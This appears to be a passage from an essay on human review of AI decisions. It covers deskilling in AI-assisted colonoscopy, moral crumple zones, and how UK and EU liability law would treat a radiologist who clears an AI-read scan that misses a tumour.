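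Specialists can also do well when they can see the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. AI help improved the pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it. It made them less accurate in only 32 readings, and the researchers attributed 12 of those to adopting the model's mistake. A pathologist can look at the tissue and reject a bad suggestion, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had only a written case and a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis. But the trial compared pathologists with and without AI, so it does not show that pathologists using AI did better than the model alone.

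Another approach is to pool human and AI answers, so that neither side reviews the other or makes the final decision. The research on 40,000 diagnoses did this, and the Max Planck Society explains that the combination was more accurate because people and AI made different errors, which cancelled out. A hospital could have a doctor and an AI system diagnose separately and then combine their answers by a fixed rule, but the legal tests require the doctor to have the authority to change the result, and this method would remove it.

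Rajpurkar proposes instead that AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would keep doctors away from the outputs they are most likely to make worse. However, where data protection law covers the decision, the cases AI reads alone would count as solely automated and come under the stricter rules.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

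All of these experiments measure reviewers who still have the skills they learned without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If the AI misses an adenoma, the doctor has to find it herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether regular use of AI had made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

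Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and from then on the date determined whether a colonoscopy used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

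Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. A trial that compared AI days with non-AI days would have made AI appear to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at finding adenomas without it.

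The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

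van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter with the same title, accepted the finding but objected to the idea that it is a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. This becomes dangerous only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

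Two other studies found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 mm, a cruder measure than adenomas. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

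Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had given it up. This explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among the 4,712 patients analysed, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Over three years, though, doctors may improve through ordinary practice, which would hide a loss of skill. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that AI generally reduces unaided skill, though it is a good reason to measure it.

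### A benchmark that falls with ability

If doctors do lose skill, a legal standard based on what they can do without AI falls too. Suppose the AI breaks down for a day and a doctor misses a growth that most of her colleagues would have found ten years earlier. Under the Bolam test, the court asks whether responsible doctors today would accept her work. If those doctors have also stopped practising without AI, they can honestly testify that they might have missed it too. On the Polish figures, 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 would learn that they had an adenoma, and courts might not find any of the doctors who missed one negligent.

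If a court held doctors to the skill their profession had before AI, it would blame a young doctor for lacking an ability that nobody had taught her. It makes more sense to look at an earlier decision, as courts do when a driver falls asleep after choosing to keep driving while tired. A hospital that knows its AI sometimes fails could be careless if it never lets its staff practise without it. *Bolitho* and *The T.J. Hooper* both allow a court to reach that conclusion even if most hospitals do the same.

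Practice without AI can harm patients if doctors do it during real examinations. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. On that evidence, some patients examined on practice days would leave with growths that AI would have found. Hospitals can avoid much of this harm by using recorded examinations for practice. A court could learn what doctors can do without AI from the separate performance records that van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

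A small loss of skill can also make review useless. With the system that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer who catches 30% of errors reduces the total number of errors from 1,000 to 970. If her catch rate falls to 25%, the total rises to 1,020, more than there would be without review. The organisation would probably not notice, because she would still be following the same procedure and signing the same form.

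### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveys 41 such policies, along with research on how judges, police officers and child welfare staff use algorithmic advice. He concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that lawmakers assumed they could.

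His second criticism is that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer critics who call an algorithm inaccurate or biased by saying that a human makes the final decision. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that human. Policies meant to protect people therefore make it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected.

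Data protection law partly supports this criticism. Once a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, the person the decision is about loses the safeguards for solely automated decisions, including the right to contest the result. Someone judged by the 2% system with the reviewer described earlier would be more likely to receive a wrong decision than someone judged by the system alone, and would have fewer ways to challenge it.

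Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and produce evidence that its human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. The agency could gather that evidence by giving its reviewers a few hundred past cases with known answers and measuring the formula's *c* and *f* before the reviewers' decisions affected anyone's benefits.

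Green's claim about ability now looks too broad, because people check some things very well. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because agencies also buy algorithms to save money or clear backlogs, and nobody can observe whether an agency would have given up its algorithm without an oversight rule. His remedy also demands a lot from public bodies that may lack the staff and political will for it. If a legislature abolished human review before the replacement was working, people would have neither in the meantime.

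### The value of being heard

Accuracy is one reason to involve a human. The policies Green studied also reflect concerns about dignity, individual justice and due process, which the formula leaves out. A woman who loses her housing benefit may want an explanation from someone who can answer her questions, and she may want to tell that person that the rent receipts are in her husband's name. She may also find it degrading that the state cut her income without any official considering her situation.

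These are good reasons to give people a hearing, but they are a poor argument for the review that organisations usually provide, because a reviewer who just approves files never explains anything to the woman or hears about the receipts. Dignity is also a weak reason to use a reviewer who makes many more mistakes than the machine. In the 2% example, the reviewer's work leaves 234 more people with a wrong decision, and most of them would probably have preferred a correct decision from a machine.

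A hearing for people who contest a decision can serve both aims. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 people object, and 120 of them have received a wrong decision. The system's error rate is 40% among the objectors, compared with 2% overall. The reviewer also hears facts that the system did not have. If she corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 10% of the correct decisions, she removes 72 errors and adds 18. The total falls from 200 to 146, whereas reviewing every file raised it to 434.

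This relies on people objecting. Those who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter may not object, and people rarely complain about mistakes in their own favour. An agency could reach some of the people who would otherwise stay silent by telephoning everyone who stands to lose a large sum. The agency can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but a tenant who wins her hearing a month after eviction may find another family living in her home. An official should therefore hear from her before the decision takes effect.

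## Who answers for harm when the human was only checking

A tenant who expects to be evicted can ask for a hearing before it happens, but a patient whose tumour nobody has noticed has nothing to contest, so her remedy is usually a later claim for compensation.

Suppose a hospital buys AI software that reads chest scans. Its radiologists used to spend ten minutes on each scan. In each eight-hour shift, they now have to check 120 scans that the software has marked clear, which leaves four minutes per scan. The software misses a small tumour near the heart on one scan, and the radiologist confirms the scan as clear. A year later, the patient learns that she has cancer, which is now much harder to treat.

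The radiologist could have prevented the harm by looking for longer, and the hospital by setting a lower target. The developer could have made the software more sensitive, though this would have caused more false alarms, or warned that it often misses tumours near the heart.

The hospital probably had the best opportunity to prevent the harm. Suppose the radiologist checks 25,000 of these scans a year, and ten of them contain a tumour. At the hospital's target of four minutes a scan, she finds four of the ten. At ten minutes she would find seven, so the target accounts for three of the six tumours she misses. The extra six minutes a scan would take 2,500 hours of radiologists' time a year, which costs £200,000 at £80 an hour. If each late diagnosis does £100,000 of harm, finding three more tumours prevents £300,000 of harm. That is more than the extra time costs, so by Hand's formula the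 hospital is careless to keep the target.

### The radiologist as a crumple zone

A claim against the radiologist would depend on whether a competent colleague would have cleared the scan. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), laboratory screeners passed abnormal cervical smears as normal. The Court of Appeal upheld findings of negligence because a competent screener would not have been confident enough to pass the smears. On that approach, the hospital's target is a weak excuse. If four minutes was too short to be confident, the radiologist should have taken longer or asked a colleague.

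In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, and the one they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to "human error" in a front-page headline.

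Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the overdoses, months of investigation had traced them to the software. She concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a well-publicised accident. Blame also depends on whether the machine visibly failed or did what its designers intended.

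As with the Therac-25, lawyers have time to investigate the missed tumour, because nobody discovers it for a year. But the miss does not show that the software failed, because every such product misses some tumours. Elish found a similar problem with the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a bad handover then counts as the pilot's failure. A software developer can get much the same protection by stating in its instructions that a radiologist must review every scan.

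Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, but courts may assign legal liability in a similar way. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites research which found that American judges regularly hold a human operator liable for accidents involving robots, instead of the people who designed or bought the machine. It also describes a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on a US destroyer with a confusing new steering system. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other ships.

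Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's original automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. But the safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she could have braked if she had been watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case supports Elish's point that more powerful people escape blame, but it is poor evidence that the operator had no control.

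A doctor can also be blamed without having to pay. An English public hospital normally pays the compensation when a doctor it employs is negligent, so the radiologist risks her reputation and her licence more than her savings. WireByte's *AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society warned in June 2026 that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for errors made by AI. The Society defends doctors against complaints and claims, so it has an interest in the argument, but a regulator's investigation can end a career even if the doctor pays no compensation.

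### Whether personal responsibility keeps reviewers careful

The best argument for holding the radiologist responsible is that she was the last person who could have found the tumour in time. If she had nothing to lose, she might agree with the software without opening the scan. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some evidence for this. In a simulated flying task with an automated aid, people who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much.

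Accountability can only change what the reviewer controls. A radiologist who takes ten minutes over each scan will finish 48 in a shift instead of her target of 120. Her manager will notice that afternoon, whereas a lawsuit over a missed tumour may arrive years later or not at all. She can practise defensive medicine and still meet the target, because sending a doubtful patient for more tests is quick. She can also protect herself by keeping records. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. If a hospital applied this to scans and each note took one minute, 120 notes would take two hours of her shift.

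A fairer rule would hold her responsible for what she could do in the time she had. She could open every scan, compare it with the patient's previous one, and tell her managers in writing that four minutes is too short. If she did those things, a regulator should look at whoever set the target. Parliament has accepted this kind of reasoning for self-driving cars, by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives, but it has not given similar protection to people who check a machine's work.

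### Why the patient's lawyers aim at the radiologist

The law on employers can encourage patients to blame the radiologist. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya explain that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and AI is not a legal person. Burges Salmon add that an employer is still liable if an employee acted wrongfully while using AI.

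Vicarious liability therefore makes the hospital pay if the radiologist was careless, but not if only the software was wrong. A patient who wants the hospital to pay has a reason to argue that the radiologist was careless, even if the patient thinks the target was the real problem. The hospital's lawyers then have to defend the radiologist, which at least gives the hospital and the radiologist a common interest during the trial.

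The patient can avoid this if the hospital owed her a non-delegable duty, one that stays with the hospital even when it engages someone else to perform it. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce did not discuss these duties in its draft but added them to the final statement. In its example, an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals in England) buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the developer caused the defect because, as Mandagere explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. After paying the patient, the trust can claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

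This duty does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's carelessness, but only if somebody had been careless. If the developer built and tested its software properly and told the hospital how often the software misses tumours, and the radiologist did all that a competent colleague would have done, the patient may receive no compensation.

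Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concluded existing English law can deal with harm from AI without a special regime. That conclusion is convincing when someone was careless, but less reassuring for a patient harmed by an ordinary error in a good tool.

### The patient who misses by one per cent

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was careless in setting the target. Courts have accepted claims of this kind before. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), the Court of Appeal held a health authority liable because its system for getting a senior doctor to a difficult birth was inadequate.

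She would have difficulty proving causation, because she must show that more time would probably have revealed the tumour. Although radiologists find 70% of these tumours at ten minutes a scan, hers was one of the six that the radiologist missed at four minutes, and ten minutes would have revealed only three of those. On the general figures, the chance that more time would have revealed her tumour is exactly 50%, and the law requires more than that. Each of the six patients could lose for the same reason, and the hospital would then pay nothing, although its target caused half of the missed diagnoses.

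Her lawyers could improve on 50% with evidence about her own scan. They could mix it with other scans and ask ten radiologists to spend ten minutes on each. If eight found the tumour, she would probably succeed on this point.

Missing records could also help the patient. Mandagere describes a principle under which judges treat a claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. If a hospital should have kept the software's output but did not, the court may therefore give her the benefit of the doubt.

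The Taskforce also suggests that courts might relax the normal test of causation where nobody can find out what an opaque AI system would otherwise have done. In a 2002 case about asbestos, the House of Lords let claimants succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased their risk of disease. But judges have been reluctant to extend such exceptions to delayed diagnosis. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have survived that long anyway.

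### Suing the developer in Britain

If neither the radiologist nor the hospital was careless, the obvious remaining target for the patient's claim is the developer. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. This rule is useful to the patient because an error that is harder to see strengthens her case against the developer while weakening her case against the radiologist. She would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and her claim might fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the problem.

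Pinsent Masons report the Taskforce's view that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This gives developers a reason to insist on human review, even if it is too quick to catch much.

Contracts then determine who finally pays. The company that sells the hospital its software may have built it on another company's AI model. A&O Shearman calls such companies a "squeezed middle", because their customers want protection from losses that their own suppliers refuse to cover.

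The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes a form of strict liability for defective products in Britain. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot probably would not, because the Act does not clearly cover software on its own. For now, a patient's rights may depend on whether the software was part of a machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act's definition of a product.

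### The European Union's new product rules

EU countries are about to remove that distinction. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies first market or put into use after 8 December 2026. Countries have to write the rules into their own law, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

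If the hospital were in Munich and had bought the software after that date, the patient could claim from the developer without proving carelessness, but she would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it.

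One missed tumour does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect software. A court would need a measure of acceptable performance, such as the results of competent radiologists or of competing products. The directive does not specify which to use, but it does provide that a product is not defective merely because a better one has reached the market.

The patient's best evidence would probably be in the developer's files. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form she can understand. Judges must protect trade secrets, but the developer cannot refuse disclosure on the grounds of secrecy alone. If the files showed that the software misses 10% of tumours overall but 30% of those near the heart, and that the developer never told hospitals this, she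 would have a strong argument that the product was defective.

Courts will also presume some facts in her favour, unless the developer proves otherwise:

- The product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
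- Either or both of these facts are true if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely.

The last presumption will probably matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact. It adds less where courts already accept a fact that is more likely than not to be true.

European courts had moved in this direction before the directive. Mondaq describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers in which the Court of Justice accepted that every device in a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. That reasoning suits software well because every copy of a version is identical.

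The directive also protects the patient from one consequence of the moral crumple zone. The developer must pay her in full even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so it cannot reduce her compensation by blaming the radiologist. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, if national law allows this.

A hospital that builds its own scan-reading software would also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. So would a hospital that substantially modifies software it bought and puts the new version into service.

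A developer could argue that its software only gave the radiologist information. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, did not make a newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for software, which the new directive expressly covers, but courts have yet to decide how far the argument applies to an AI system's answers.

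The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A client whose lawyer relied on AI and missed a price increase would have to sue in contract, negligence or some other branch of law, as would an applicant whom software wrongly refused a loan.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people who were careless with AI, including organisations that used it. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

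Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn liability proposal back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialists and greens called for new liability rules in an October debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

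Kokalari's answer does not help someone who needs compensation, because the AI Act regulates how companies design and use their systems but does not require them to pay the people they injure. Yet the withdrawn proposal might not have helped the tumour patient either. Its introductory text excluded cases in which AI only advised a human who then made the decision, on the grounds that the harm was easy to trace to the human. That assumption is doubtful when the human has four minutes to decide and usually agrees with the AI. If the Commission revives the proposal, it should reconsider this exclusion.

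### Making the user pay without proof of fault

Legislators could go further and make any organisation that uses AI pay for the harm the AI causes, even if nobody was careless. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability of this kind for high-risk AI, with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission never proposed it. *Humans Outside the Loop*, by the law professor Charlotte Tschider, proposes shifting liability from the people checking an AI system to those who create it.

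The argument for making the hospital pay is that it chose the software, set the target and can insure itself. A court would not have to decide how many minutes a scan needs, because the hospital would have a financial reason to work that out. If all six patients claim, the hospital pays £600,000 a year at four minutes a scan. At ten minutes it pays £300,000 in compensation and £200,000 for the extra staff time, which saves it £100,000 a year.

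The main objection is that the rule could discourage hospitals from using AI that helps patients. Suppose that two radiologists without AI would miss 12 tumours among the same patients, and that patients could prove carelessness in three of those cases. The hospital would owe £300,000 under ordinary negligence law. If it switched to AI with the four-minute check, it would miss only six tumours but owe £600,000. Abbott identified the same problem with strict liability for automated cranes.

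The trouble comes from applying strict liability only to AI. If the hospital had to pay for every tumour it missed, it would owe £1.2 million without AI and £600,000 with it. But such a rule would be a major change to medical law, and courts would still need to separate the harm done by the delay from the harm the cancer would have done anyway.

Another option is to compensate injured patients from a fund, regardless of fault. New Zealand's national accident scheme, which began in 1974, covers many injuries from medical treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance scheme relies partly on whether an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury. Even a no-fault scheme may therefore need a human benchmark, and its rules would have to specify whether that specialist is assumed to have AI assistance.

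A fund can pay a patient sooner than a lawsuit can, and the patient does not have to accuse the radiologist of anything. The radiologist then has less reason to hide a mistake, which helps the hospital learn from it. But a fund has more people to pay, so it usually pays each of them less. It can also weaken the incentive to be careful, depending on how it raises its money.

| Who pays for the six missed tumours | Hospital's cost at four minutes a scan | Hospital's cost at ten minutes a scan |
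|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because no patient can prove causation | £0 | £200,000 |
| The hospital, under strict liability, if every patient claims | £600,000 | £500,000 |
| The hospital, under strict liability, if half of the patients claim | £300,000 | £350,000 |
| A fund to which every hospital contributes £250,000 | £250,000 | £450,000 |

Of these arrangements, only strict liability gives the hospital a financial reason to allow radiologists more time. It stops working if too many patients never discover that an earlier scan showed their tumour. A fund could create the same incentive by charging hospitals according to how many tumours they miss, but it would need reliable figures, which hospitals would have a reason to dispute.

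The Product Liability Directive lets countries use compensation schemes for people who cannot recover under its rules because nobody is liable or the liable company no longer has the money. It says these schemes should preferably not use public funds. Funding a scheme through a charge on each sale of medical AI would meet that preference and ensure that patients harmed by a bankrupt developer's product still received something.

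### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Compensation comes after the harm, so it also matters what the hospital wanted the radiologist to achieve. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a human to a machine because the two are good at different things, and wrongly assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. They may instead give the human a job that nobody does well, such as staying alert for rare errors.

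"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles that a human in the loop may have. The person may correct errors, take over if the system fails, give reasons for decisions, or protect the dignity of the people those decisions affect. The person may also take responsibility, show that something has been done about the risks of automation, slow the system down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people use the system. One person often has several of these roles at once, and the roles have different requirements.

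| Job | Time | Authority | Information | Can the radiologist do it in four minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Enough to form her own view | To change the result | The scan, earlier scans and the software's known weaknesses | Only partly |
| Take over if the software fails | Enough to read every scan unaided | To stop using the software | A warning that it has failed | No, because 120 scans would take 20 hours |
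| Give reasons | Enough to prepare an explanation | None over the result | How the software reached its answer | Rarely |
| Treat the patient with dignity | Enough for a conversation | To act on what the patient tells her | The patient's own account | No, because they never meet |
| Take responsibility fairly | As much as correcting errors needs | To make the final decision and refuse an unsafe workload | Everything needed to judge the scan | No |
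| Absorb liability | None | None | None | Yes |

The table extends Crootof and colleagues' point that how much power a human needs depends on her role. Someone who corrects errors has to be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into the decision but no power over it, and someone whose only function is to absorb liability can be powerless. Crootof and colleagues would hold a reviewer responsible only if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

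They want lawmakers to specify which job the human checker is meant to do, or to make organisations specify it. The hospital in the example would presumably write that its radiologist corrects errors. A regulator could then ask what share of errors she corrects at four minutes a scan, and the hospital would be embarrassed to answer four in ten. No hospital would write that she is there to absorb liability, although that is the only job in the table she can fully do.

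Crootof and colleagues also give an example that supports human review. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole improvement. Nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong, so review was not enough and the state needed to repair or abandon the system.

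### Checking every scan or testing the whole system

In US rail regulation, Crootof and colleagues found a better model than adding a reviewer. Companies that design automatic train-stopping systems must account for how much information a human operator can process. A medical regulator could similarly approve scan-reading software only with a maximum reading speed, based on tests of radiologists and the software together. That would make the hospital's target part of the product's safety rules. It would also close the gap Elish found in autopilot certification, because a bad handover would count as a system failure.

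*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports this approach. It argues that when human review fails, the cause is often outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should avoid making reviewers scapegoats.

Once a hospital can measure how well its radiologists and software work together, it can also stop giving every scan the same time. Suppose the software gives each result a confidence score, and seven of the ten tumours are in the fifth of scans with the lowest scores.

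| How radiologists check 25,000 scans | Hours a year | Tumours missed |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes for every scan | 1,667 | 6 |
| Ten minutes for every scan | 4,167 | 3 |
| Ten minutes for the least certain fifth, four for the rest | 2,167 | About 4 |
| Ten minutes for the least certain fifth, none for the rest | 833 | About 5 |

Radiologists who ignored four-fifths of the scans would take half the time and miss fewer tumours than they do by hurrying through all of them. The third plan seems the best use of time, because it finds two more tumours than the current arrangement for 500 extra hours. Both plans depend on the software reporting lower certainty on the scans it gets wrong, which the hospital would have to test.

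A random audit would be a poor test here because a sample of 1,000 scans would have about a two in three chance of containing none of the ten tumours. The hospital would learn far more by running the software on 400 old scans from patients who turned out to have cancer. If 50 of the tumours were near the heart and the software missed 15 of them, the hospital would discover the weakness that harmed its patient. It could repeat the test in an afternoon whenever the developer updated the software.

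Testing shows general patterns but does not detect the tumour in a particular patient's scan. A hospital therefore also needs to review some scans individually, focusing on the cases where tests show that review helps.

A hospital may avoid testing if the results could be used against it. If it learns that radiologists find only four in ten of the missed tumours at four minutes a scan, a patient's lawyer can ask why it kept that target. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter regulation for organisations that define a reviewer's job honestly, and letting courts presume bad faith if organisations refuse. Courts could similarly presume that a review was inadequate unless the hospital had tested it.

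The plan in which nobody looks at 20,000 of the scans would also change who answers for a mistake. A patient whose tumour was missed in one of those scans could not blame a radiologist, so the hospital could not be vicariously liable for a radiologist's negligence. Under English negligence law, she might have no claim if the hospital had chosen and tested the software carefully. A legislature that wants hospitals to use radiologists' time this way should first make sure that such patients can get compensation from the hospital, the developer or a fund.
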